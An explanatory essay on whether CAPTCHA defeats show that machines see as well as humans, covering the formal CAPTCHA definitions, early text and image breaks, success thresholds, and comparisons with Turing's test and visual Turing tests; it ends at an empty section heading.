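# What CAPTCHA defeats reveal about whether machines see as well as humans

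## CAPTCHAs and three meanings of perceptual parity

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website uses to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program. A computer generates and grades the test, which is meant to be one that most people pass and programs fail. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford coined the name at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000, as an acronym of "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), the search engine AltaVista had already put a distorted-text test on the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing, in 1997.

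Websites use CAPTCHAs against bots, programs that open accounts, copy content, post fake reviews or buy up scarce goods faster than any person could. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the body that sets web standards, lists ticketing, email, blogging and social media among the services that want to admit only people. The classifieds site Kijiji tells its users in *Trouble With Captcha* that it wants to keep out spam. Rijo describes the original idea as economic. The task should take a person almost no effort and software a lot, so that anyone who wants ten thousand accounts has to repeat that effort ten thousand times. On that view, a CAPTCHA can be useful without stopping every bot. Automated requests made up 57.4% of all requests for web pages in the week to 5 June 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites.

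To see which CAPTCHAs people encounter, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, manually checked 200 of the most popular websites, trying to open an account wherever they could. They found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68 sites, slider puzzles on 14, distorted text on another 14, and small games on nine. These are lower bounds, since the researchers did not try every function of every site. They also cite a larger count by the firm BuiltWith, in which reCAPTCHA accounts for 97.3% of 15.2 million websites with a CAPTCHA. Reports that a program has beaten "CAPTCHAs" are therefore often about one company's product.

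### What the visitor has to do

Distorted text is the oldest familiar kind of CAPTCHA. The visitor sees an image of a few warped characters and types them into a box. Searles and colleagues gave human participants three versions: four unobstructed characters, five characters with some masking, and moving characters.

In an image grid, the visitor picks out pictures of a named thing. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) illustrates the three forms that Google uses. In the first, the visitor sees nine separate photographs and clicks every one that contains stairs. In the second, a single photograph is divided into sixteen squares, and the visitor clicks those that contain part of a motorcycle. In the third, the visitor clicks photographs of crosswalks, and a new photograph replaces each one clicked, until no crosswalks remain.

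Interactive puzzles require the visitor to move something or compare several things. In a slider puzzle, the visitor drags a missing piece into a picture while the software checks the timing and accuracy of the movement. In a rotation puzzle, the visitor turns an object with arrow buttons. A variant shows an object in several orientations and asks the visitor to choose the upright one. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of an odd-one-out puzzle, in which the task was to find the shape that did not match the others.

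Some current systems set no puzzle. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, which Google released in 2018, gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 based on signals such as cursor movements, browser characteristics and the reputation of the network address, and most websites treat 0.5 as the dividing line. Passing this kind of check requires no vision, so it is no evidence about how well machines see. The same is true to a lesser extent of image grids, because a pass can depend partly on the visitor's behaviour. When Shet (2014) announced the "I'm not a robot" tickbox in *Are you a robot?*, Google's software already analysed behaviour and showed a puzzle only when that analysis was inconclusive. Some defeats involve no machine vision because bot operators have long paid people to solve the puzzles, a practice that Communications of the ACM's *verification systems face an identity crisis* lists among the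 earliest ways round these controls.

Software can nonetheless solve the familiar puzzles. Shet reported in 2014 that, in Google's research, software could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Ten years later, Plesner and colleagues solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, up from 68–71% in earlier work. By 2026, general-purpose models could solve visual CAPTCHAs without being trained to, according to a research abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*. That September, Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA game, but within days Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped a bot.

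### The systems and the yardsticks

The general-purpose models in these reports are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A user can ask one how many chairs are in a photograph or what a road sign means, without anyone building a separate program for each task. This is the main difference from a narrow solver, which is built or trained for one kind of CAPTCHA and is useless for anything else.

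A model that only produces text can state where the gap in a slider puzzle is, but it cannot drag the piece. To do that, it has to work as an agent, which looks at the screen, clicks or types, and looks again to see what changed. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that OpenAI's early Computer-Using Agent read the pixels of the screen, operated a virtual mouse and keyboard, and used the feedback to deal with its mistakes. When an agent fails a CAPTCHA, the cause is not always a failure to see. It can identify the right square but click beside it, or find the answer after the puzzle has expired.

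A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers and a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Some benchmarks consist of CAPTCHAs, including one that *CAPTURE* (2025) proposes for large vision-language models. The paper argues that a good CAPTCHA benchmark should cover both common types and the newest designs, and should balance easy and hard items. A model's score will still reflect the mix its makers chose.

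A live CAPTCHA, by contrast, generates a puzzle for each visitor by combining randomly chosen elements, rather than using a fixed list of questions. Its challenge distribution is the set of puzzles it can produce and the probability of each. For example, a generator that draws four characters from the 26 letters and ten digits can produce 36⁴ = 1,679,616 strings. If it also bends and shifts the characters at random, two visitors will hardly ever get the same image. But all the images come from the same distribution, so a program tested on an image it has never seen may have trained on a hundred thousand others that differ only in which characters appear and how far they lean.

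An accuracy figure is an average over such a distribution. If p(x) is the probability of puzzle x, and c(x) is the chance that the solver gets it right, then

accuracy = Σ p(x) · c(x),

with the sum running over all the puzzles the test can produce. Rare puzzles hardly count. Take a solver that always fails on one type of puzzle and always succeeds on the rest. If the difficult type makes up one puzzle in a hundred, the solver scores 99%. If the website changes the mixture so that the type makes up half, the same solver scores 50%, although nothing about its vision has changed.

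### Three readings of "as well as humans"

People who write about these results often draw broader conclusions from them. *CAPTURE* describes large vision-language models as having "abilities akin to human visual capabilities". Plesner and colleagues go further and suggest that a good CAPTCHA in some sense marks "the exact boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human". If that were right, a program that beats the test would have crossed a general boundary between machines and people. Whether it has depends on the meaning of perceptual parity, the claim that machines see as well as humans do. The phrase has at least three meanings, each requiring different evidence.

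The most modest meaning of perceptual parity is **equal scores on a given test**. The program solves at least as large a share of the puzzles as people do, under stated conditions. This claim can be checked quickly if the test and the people are specified. "The human score" is the score of a particular group, usually sighted and familiar with the web. W3C points out that visual CAPTCHAs shut out many blind users and burden people with dyslexia or other learning disabilities, and that tests built on English characters exclude many people who do not read English.

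A stronger claim is **equal ability to handle new visual tasks**. Someone who has never seen a slider puzzle can read the instruction, see the gap and drag the piece across without practicing on thousands of examples. A machine matches people in this sense if it would do about as well as they would on visual tasks that nobody had prepared it for. A new task here means a new kind of task, or at least a marked change in an old one, so another four-character CAPTCHA from the same generator does not count. No single test can settle the claim, because it covers tasks that no one has yet devised. Evidence can only build up as researchers try tasks that are less and less like the system's training data.

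The remaining meaning is **similar processing and errors**, where the machine uses the same sort of information in the image as people do and gets the same puzzles wrong. Scores alone are a poor guide to this. People and a program could each solve 90 of 100 puzzles but share no mistakes, if most people miss puzzles 1 to 10 and the program misses puzzles 91 to 100. Shared mistakes would be some evidence that they process images similarly, but not proof, because two quite different methods can both fail on a blurred picture.

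Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. The owner of a ticket website needs to know only whether bots score high enough to get in. Someone who wonders how a machine would handle an unfamiliar street or a new kind of medical scan needs to know how well it does on new tasks. Similarity of errors interests mainly vision scientists, but it also matters to people who check a machine's work. They tend to look hardest at difficult cases, so they may miss a mistake on a picture that people find easy.

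A hypothetical program shows how the three meanings differ. It correctly reads every four-character image from the generator above, all in one font and with one range of distortion. People occasionally misread such images, so the program scores at least as well as they do and has parity in the sense of equal scores on that test.

If the website drew a few lines across the characters or set them moving, most people would slow down a little and carry on. The program might too, but its perfect record gives no reason to expect it, because every image in that record was still and free of lines. If it were shown nine photographs and told to click the ones with stairs, it could not even return an answer of the right form, because it can only produce four characters. It lacks people's ability to handle new visual tasks. The solver that Plesner and colleagues built is a real, less extreme example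 of a similar limitation. It solved all of the image challenges, but it could sort pictures into only 13 classes, such as buses, bridges and hydrants, so it could not label a teapot.

The program's errors also differ from human ones, because it makes none on this test, while people sometimes type the letter O for a zero. The score doesn't show whether the program's processing resembles a person's. The program might trace the strokes of each character much as a reader does, or it might rely on a statistical quirk of the font that no reader has noticed, and it would score 100% either way.

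The example is deliberately one-sided, since a vision-language model is not confined to four characters. When such a model passes a CAPTCHA that no one trained it to pass, the result may well be stronger evidence of parity than a narrow solver's perfect score, but the pass alone doesn't show how much stronger. For both kinds of system, the question is whether defeating a CAPTCHA is evidence only that the machine matches human scores on that test, or also that it can handle new visual tasks as well as humans do, or even that it processes images and makes errors in similar ways.

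## What breaking a CAPTCHA proves by definition

The computer scientists who coined the word CAPTCHA defined it so that breaking one would have to be an advance in AI. *CAPTCHA*, which von Ahn, Blum and colleagues presented at the Eurocrypt cryptography conference in Warsaw in May 2003, borrowed its method from cryptography. Cryptographers usually cannot prove outright that a code is safe. They assume that nobody can quickly solve some hard arithmetic problem, such as factoring a 1024-bit number, and prove that anyone who broke the code could solve it. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved AI problem. They also could not prove outright that no program can pass a test that people pass, because if the brain is a kind of machine, at least one program already does.

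### The definitions

An AI problem, in their sense, is a triple P = (S, D, f). S is the set of instances, such as every distorted image a generator can produce. D is a probability distribution over S, which for a CAPTCHA is the distribution its challenges are drawn from. The function f gives the right answer to each instance, such as the word in the image.

A program A is a (δ, τ) solution to the problem if it never runs for longer than τ and if

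Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ,

where x is an instance drawn at random from D. So δ is a success rate averaged over D. A program that reads 80% of a generator's images and takes at most a minute over each is a (0.8, one minute) solution. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution and AI researchers agree that one would be hard to find. Some people, though not necessarily many, must be able to do better than δ. Hardness is therefore a matter of expert opinion at a given date. Von Ahn and colleagues defend this by pointing out that cryptography also rests on assumptions that its practitioners merely agree on.

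The test is a program V that sends a challenge and accepts or rejects whoever answered. The success of a person or a program over V is the probability that V accepts. V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the population has success greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people would each pass more than 90% of the time. Only trials with people can establish whether V meets this definition, and the result may depend on their language or eyesight.

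A test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions. First, it is (α, β)-human executable. Second, there exist a (δ, τ)-hard problem P and a program A such that A is a (δ, τ) solution to P whenever it can call a program B with success greater than η over V. The number η is the pass rate above which a program has beaten the test. A turns instances of P into challenges for B and turns B's replies into answers to P, which cryptographers call a reduction.

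The "win-win" argument follows from the definition. If no program exceeds η on a test that meets the definition, the website can tell people from programs. If some program does, the reduction turns it into a solution to a problem that AI researchers had failed to solve. Von Ahn also hoped for the second outcome. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) quotes him as wanting people to break the tests "because we want people to do good AI".

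### One set of images, one set of distortions

The clearest reduction in the 2003 paper concerns PIX, a test in which the visitor names what a distorted image shows. Distorted-word CAPTCHAs are a special case, with the word as the name. The proof is short:

1. The website draws an image i from a distribution of images I and a distortion t from a distribution of distortions T. It sends the visitor t(i), the distorted image.
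2. A program B replies with a label. The website accepts if the reply equals λ(i), the correct label of the original image, and arrives in time.
3. B's success over the test is therefore the probability that B(t(i)) = λ(i), with i drawn from I and t from T.
4. The AI problem consists of the same distorted images, with the same probabilities and the same right answers. B's success rate on the problem is the same number, so A only has to hand B the image and pass on the reply.

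Every step of the proof refers to I, T and λ. If the website changes any of them, it sets a different AI problem that the proof doesn't cover. If a program reads 80% of a generator's images and the website then draws half its images from a new distribution, the old result guarantees a success rate of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The program may do much better, but only an experiment can show that.

Von Ahn and colleagues treat each choice of images and distortions as a separate problem. They observe that if no single program works for all choices, some choice is still hard and can serve as the basis of another CAPTCHA. To support a claim about vision in general, a program would have to work for every choice people can handle.

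Another test in the paper, MATCHA, has a less trivial proof and a weaker guarantee. The visitor sees two images and answers whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. A program B that is good at this can also help to identify which of N known images lies behind a distorted one. It compares the distorted image with all N in turn, and A picks at random among those that B declares a match. But every comparison is an opportunity for a false match. If B passes MATCHA with probability η, the proof guarantees a success rate on the identification problem of only

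δ ≥ η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With η = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.99/21, or about 4.7%, well above the 0.1% that a random guess would achieve if all the images were equally likely. Still, a near-perfect score on the test guarantees a success rate of only about 4.7% on a closely related problem with the same images and distortions.

### Missing proofs and shortcuts

The reduction for PIX is easy because the AI problem and the test are the same task. A break would reveal more if the test had a reduction to a broader problem, such as reading text under distortions that the test does not use. Deployed CAPTCHAs rarely had one. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved such a reduction for the test at Yahoo, which they had designed. Robinson reported in 2002 that Blum still hoped to prove theorems that would tie CAPTCHAs to hard AI problems.

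Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda (2009), in *Remotely Telling Humans and Computers Apart*, surveyed the CAPTCHAs then in use and concluded that the difficulty of an AI problem does not easily carry over to a test based on it. The generator usually produces a small and much easier part of the problem its designers had in mind. Design flaws can then let a program find the answer without solving even that part. One site asked visitors to work out a mathematical expression but used one-digit figures, so the answer was often zero or another small integer. On some types of expression, guessing such a number could be right up to 93% of the time.

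The CAPTCHA Asirra showed 12 photographs and asked which were cats and which were dogs. A rule that looked only at the size of the image file classified over 58% of single photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors were independent, a rule with 58% accuracy would get all 12 right about once in 690 tries (0.58¹² ≈ 0.00145), compared with once in 4,096 for guessing.

Neither shortcut contradicts the theorem. The definition of a solution doesn't restrict the method, so a program that answers "zero" to everything can be a formally correct solution to the problem that the generator sets. The premise that the problem was hard is false. Von Ahn and colleagues foresaw blind guessing, and they count only programs that do better than always giving the most likely answer. This requirement excludes the program that always answers "zero" but not the file-size rule, which beats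 chance without analyzing what the photograph shows.

Other breaks fall outside the theorem. According to Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda, some websites put the answer in the web address or in a hidden field of the form, and others let a program reuse the session of a puzzle whose answer it already has. A program can exploit these faults without analyzing the image.

The definition in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) requires a CAPTCHA's code and data to be public, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle. Without this rule, an attacker could win by obtaining a secret list of answers, which would advance nothing. But the rule also lets a program look up any undistorted picture in the public database, so PIX has to distort its pictures. Robinson points out that recognising a distorted picture from a known collection is a different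 problem from the one that inspired the test.

The "win-win" argument therefore omits a third outcome, in which a program gets through and nobody learns anything about AI. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All*, a 2021 survey, advises designers to abandon hard AI problems because machine-learning programs had broken so many tests based on them. If designers follow that advice, breaking a CAPTCHA will no longer imply, even by definition, that a hard AI problem has been solved.

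### What the early breaks contributed

Von Ahn and Blum could still cite a break that had taught researchers something. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, attacked two tests from Blum's group. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed one distorted word on a messy background. Gimpy showed overlapping pairs of words, and the visitor had to name three of the words. Their 2003 paper, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, reported success rates of 92% on EZ-Gimpy and 33% on Gimpy.

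Mori and Malik's program describes a shape by how the points along its edges lie relative to one another, then searches for the known shape that fits best. Malik and a former student, Serge Belongie, had developed the technique earlier for recognising objects of any kind. The project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists other uses of the technique, including finding people in photographs, matching handwritten digits and recognising three-dimensional objects. Blum told Robinson that he was impressed and grateful, particularly because the method was so general.

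He had good reason, but the evidence that the method is general comes from its other uses, not from the 92%. A program made only for Yahoo's images could have had the same score. Mori and Malik note that the tests are easier than ordinary scenes because the words are flat and the viewing angle and lighting never change. Their program also had the list of 561 words that EZ-Gimpy drew from. But the CAPTCHAs gave them a practically unlimited supply of images with clutter designed to confuse programs. They found that single letters cut out of a Gimpy image are nearly illegible even to people, so a program has to match whole words. This result about recognition in clutter could be useful well beyond Yahoo's sign-up page.

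In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) attacked six text CAPTCHAs and found that the remaining difficulty for their programs was locating the characters. The programs recognised 82–96% of single characters once they had located them, but on one test they located all the characters in only 10% of the images.

A designer can also choose a distribution of problems that are worth solving for their own sake. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) used words that text-recognition software had failed to read in scanned books. A program that could read those words would help to digitise old books, even if it could do nothing else.

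### Why one pass in a hundred counts as a break

Mori and Malik considered a 33% success rate enough to make Gimpy useless, since a program could flood a website with thousands of requests. Security researchers set the limit far lower. Chellapilla and colleagues wanted people to pass about 90% of the time and programs no more than once in 10,000 tries, or 0.01%. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)*, a companion paper by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), describes the aim as making an attack unprofitable, and a failed attempt costs an attacker almost nothing. EZ-Gimpy fails the 0.01% standard even against a program that can't read it, because a blind guess from its 561 words is right about 0.18% of the time.

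*Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, 2011) counts a CAPTCHA as broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles. It considers a 0.01% threshold too ambitious, partly because random guesses can succeed. It recommends measuring the success rate on at least 1,000 puzzles the program has not seen before, so that a single easy puzzle cannot determine the result.

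A 1% success rate is enough because the tries can be repeated. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of failing all k tries is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one pass in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per try | At least one pass in 5 tries | At least one pass in 100 tries |
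|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (limit for programs, 2005) | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1% (limit for programs, 2011) | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| 90% (target for people) | 99.999% | almost 100% |

A spammer cares more about getting many accounts than about passing a CAPTCHA once. At a 1% success rate, opening ten thousand accounts takes a million tries on average, which is little work for a program but far too much for a person.

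The assumption that attempts are independent can fail. Robinson describes an earlier program that solved about 20% of Yahoo's puzzles but always the same ones, so Yahoo could have blocked it by removing those images. *COGNITION* (2025) notes that real services usually cap the attempts per session, so it reports the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts as well as on the first. With three tries allowed, a program with a 1% success rate gets in about 3% of the time. An attacker who can use 100 network addresses with three tries each gets 300 tries and a 95% chance of at least one pass. Even a tight cap does little to stop stronger programs. *Robot Visions* (2026) calculates that a model with 43.5% success on single reCAPTCHA challenges would pass at least one of five about 94% of the time.

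The website can use repetition too. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that a program with a 10% pass rate has only a 1% chance of passing twice in a row. People also fail more often when they have to pass twice, but the website can allow some mistakes. If it sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers, someone who solves 90% of single puzzles gets in 99.1% of the time, and a program that solves 10% gets in 0.9% of the time. The website can widen any gap between people and programs this way, but everyone has to solve more puzzles.

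The low threshold makes sense for security, but it weakens the second half of the "win-win". With η = 0.01, the theorem for PIX turns a successful attack into a program that labels one image in a hundred correctly, which few people would call solving a problem in vision. Bursztein and colleagues broke 13 of 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites, but their program solved between 1% and 10% of the tests from two of those sites, Baidu and Skyrock. By an optimistic estimate, people solved 90–93% of Baidu's. Even a much better program can break a test without matching people on it. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) reports on one that solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's distorted text, compared with 87.4% for people.

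## How a CAPTCHA differs from Turing's test

CAPTCHA's full name includes the words "Turing test", so news that software has beaten one can sound like news that a machine has passed the test Alan Turing described in 1950. Both tests try to tell people from computers by their answers. But Turing's judge is a person who can ask about anything and follow up on the replies, whereas a website using a CAPTCHA has no human judge.

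### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later writers usually have the interrogator choose between a computer and a person of either sex.

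Typing hides the players' voices and looks. It also keeps out pictures, so a machine could pass without being able to see. Otherwise, the interrogator can raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

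Turing compares the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question follows from the previous answer, so a candidate that had memorised only the poem would soon be unable to answer.

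Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Machines have since done better than that. *Guilty until proven human*, by mayankagrawalphd, reports that participants in a March 2025 study at the University of California San Diego judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual person. This success in typed conversation evidently did not carry over to image puzzles. The same newsletter describes a trial of agents built on three other models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, in which none solved more than 2% of the grids where an object stretches across several squares.

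### Naor's proposal and the "reverse Turing test"

A website with thousands of new visitors a day can't have a human interrogator question each one. In *Verification of a human in the loop* (1996), the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed automating the questioning. Before handling a request, a web service would give the user a problem that people find easy but the best known programs fail a noticeable share of the time. He also discussed using such problems against junk mail.

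Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs of Access*, lists the properties that Naor wanted:

- A computer can generate many problems together with their solutions.
- People solve them quickly and with few errors, by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters.
- Programs often fail, even if their makers know exactly how the generator works.
- The problem is short to state and takes up little space on the screen.

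Because a computer must produce the solutions, a CAPTCHA can't do most of what Turing's examiner does. It couldn't use a stored answer to judge whether the reply about Christmas was a good one, for example. Instead, the program starts with the answer. It picks a word and then distorts its image, so it can grade a puzzle that it couldn't solve. This limits it to puzzles that a program can build from a known answer.

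Naor's unpublished manuscript contained no finished test. AltaVista's distorted-text test followed in 1997. Yahoo later wanted a test too, because bots were joining its chat rooms and pointing people to advertising sites. Baird and Popat (2002) report in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* that in September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, challenged Manuel Blum and his students at Carnegie Mellon to design an "easy to use reverse Turing test". In this early use of the phrase, "reverse" means that a machine, rather than a person, judges whether the other party is human.

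Others have used "reverse Turing test" for a game in which both players pretend to be a computer. Turing had already noted that a man would do badly at pretending to be a machine, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. The inventors of the CAPTCHA avoided the phrase because of this double meaning and preferred "automated Turing test", but in writing about CAPTCHAs "reverse Turing test" usually has Manber's sense. Yampolskiy adds two more names, "human interactive proof" and "mandatory human participation". "Human interactive proof" can be broader, since Baird and Popat also apply it to tests that show someone is an adult or a particular person.

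PessimalPrint, an early example, shows how narrow such a test can be. Baird, Allison Coates and Richard Fateman had a program choose one of 70 common English words, set it in one of a few typefaces and degrade the image to imitate bad printing and scanning. They tried it on ten graduate students and three commercial text-reading programs, and found settings at which the students could always read the word and the programs never could. This was a real gap between people and software in 2001, but closing it would have shown only that a program could recognise 70 words in bad print.

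### Side by side

| | Turing's imitation game | A CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person | A program |
| Next question | Can depend on all earlier answers | Comes from a generator fixed in advance |
| Subject matter | Anything people can discuss in typed words | One or a few kinds of puzzle, often visual |
| Length | Five minutes in Turing's prediction, an hour in some later versions | Usually seconds |
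| What counts as passing | The judge mistakes the machine for a person often enough | The visitor gives enough correct answers |
| Must a machine generate and grade the questions? | No | Yes |

A machine does well in Turing's test by resembling a person, mistakes included. A CAPTCHA that grades only the answer rewards accuracy instead, so a program passes even if it reads distorted text better than any person.

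A CAPTCHA does have advantages as a measuring instrument. Human judges are easy to fool, as the philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He describes a short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Stock replies don't work on a CAPTCHA, because a program grades the answer by comparing five typed characters with the five it has stored. Researchers can also run a CAPTCHA thousands of times under the same conditions to estimate precisely the success rate on that one kind of puzzle.

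### What an adaptive questioner can find

Suppose a vision system can handle 95 of 100 kinds of visual task and always fails at the other five, one of which is counting overlapping objects. A CAPTCHA built on one of the 95 will never reveal these weaknesses, however many puzzles it includes. Even ten questions drawn at random from all 100 kinds would miss all five weaknesses about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

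A questioner who can adapt needs only one clue. If the system gives an odd answer about a pile of coins, she can ask about a pile of leaves, then about stacked chairs, until she knows whether the first answer was a slip. Before she has a clue, she may do no better than the random draw. But a long conversation gives her many chances to find one, and after each correct answer she can leave a subject the system has mastered and try another.

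Some CAPTCHAs react to the visitor, such as Google's grid with replacement photographs, but the new photographs come from the same generator and the instruction stays the same. Larger changes come between versions, when a company notices that bots are getting through and its engineers design something else. A program that beats one version hasn't faced those changes, so its pass is weaker evidence of general ability than a pass in a long, searching conversation would be. Beating one new design after another with no retraining would be stronger evidence, because people who had seen earlier systems succeed would in effect be choosing the system's next questions.

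### Block's objection

Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect record in Turing's test wouldn't prove that a machine is intelligent, because the test measures only behaviour and not the process that produces it. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. The machine stores the list, and after each sentence the interrogator types, it finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

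Another of his examples is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly but shows no skill of his own. Bot operators do much the same when they forward CAPTCHAs to paid workers.

Block extended the argument to vision. He imagined Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could list every sequence with a suitable response, and a robot using the list could act on everything it saw without any processing that deserves to be called understanding.

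On a rough estimate that Block himself considers, the machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that its size doesn't matter, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity for sensible replies, and a machine only has to be conceivable to refute a definition.

In the main reply, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) agrees that passing can't logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that it can rule out Block's machine for all practical purposes. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Such a proof lets a questioner establish a claim with very high probability by putting unpredictable challenges to whoever makes it. If a machine that has to fit inside the physical universe keeps passing, it can't be working from a list of stored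 conversations.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a list could last. He took speech to carry about 16.7 bits of information per second, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word. The number of possible conversations then doubles with every extra 0.06 seconds. A store of S bits can cover a test of at most

t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

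Even with a store the size of the universe and one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, t is only 36.6 seconds, far short of Turing's five minutes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the machine couldn't fetch a reply from the far side of such a store in time, and this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit falls to 5.6 seconds.

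Shieber's calculation rules out pure memorisation but not other shortcuts. Block had suggested that a smaller store combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, answers the objection differently, arguing that a programmer might produce the giant table automatically from a working model of a human mind, in which case it is no longer obvious that the result lacks intelligence. He also notes that the table works only if the time limit is fixed in advance and the judges don't compare notes.

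A lookup table of stored answers can be much smaller for a typical CAPTCHA than for Turing's test. Suppose an interrogator has 1,000 possible remarks at each of three turns. The table has to hold a reply to every opening remark, every sequence of two and every sequence of three, about a billion replies in all (1,000 + 1,000² + 1,000³). For three puzzles from a CAPTCHA with 1,000 possible puzzles, it needs only 1,000 answers, because the right answer to one puzzle doesn't depend on the others. By Shieber's measure, the 1,679,616 strings that a four-character CAPTCHA can produce amount to 20.7 bits, the same as 1.2 seconds of conversation.

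Because a CAPTCHA distorts its images at random, a program usually can't store every image and has to learn which differences between them to ignore. A long, varied conversation would probably expose a program that had learned this for only one CAPTCHA generator. But a CAPTCHA gives the program only the kind of puzzle it was built to solve, so we can learn very little from a pass about how it produced its answers.

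### The visual Turing test

Since Turing's interrogator can't show the candidate a picture, several researchers have tried to adapt his test to vision, keeping different parts of it. The online demonstration *Visual Turing Test* keeps the human judge. It shows the judge characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, then two sets of new characters in the same style, one drawn by people and the other by a program. The judge has to say which is which. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* keeps the comparison with people but drops the conversation. It proposes checking artificial neural networks against ten known properties of early human vision, such as how sensitivity to contrast depends on the fineness of a pattern.

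The version that Donald Geman and colleagues proposed in 2015 keeps the sequence of questions. A program generates yes-or-no questions about a photograph of a street. A human operator supplies the right answer to each one, or rejects the question as ambiguous. The vision system then answers the questions one at a time and receives the correct answer to each before getting the next. For example, the program might first establish that there is exactly one person in a marked area, then ask whether that person is carrying something, and then whether they are talking to someone else.

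The program chooses questions whose two possible answers are about equally likely, given the earlier questions and answers. A system that relies on what streets usually look like, without seeing the particular street, will get only about half the answers right. The score measures how well the system recognises objects, their attributes and the relations between them in a real scene.

This design falls between Turing's test and a CAPTCHA. Its questions build on one another and cover far more than a single puzzle type. But each question assumes the correct answers to earlier ones, even if the system got them wrong, so the questioner doesn't pursue the system's mistakes. The test also uses a fixed vocabulary, and extending it to new photographs takes a lot of work because it needs an operator.

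Geman and colleagues' test didn't become the standard. Most researchers turned to visual question answering, in which people write questions about thousands of images in advance and software compares a system's answers with stored human ones. These benchmarks are easy to run and allow questions in ordinary language, but every system gets the same questions, and none of them depends on an earlier answer. In early collections, some answers were so common that a system could often guess right without using the image, which Geman and colleagues had designed their questions to prevent.

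## How programs pass by learning one kind of challenge

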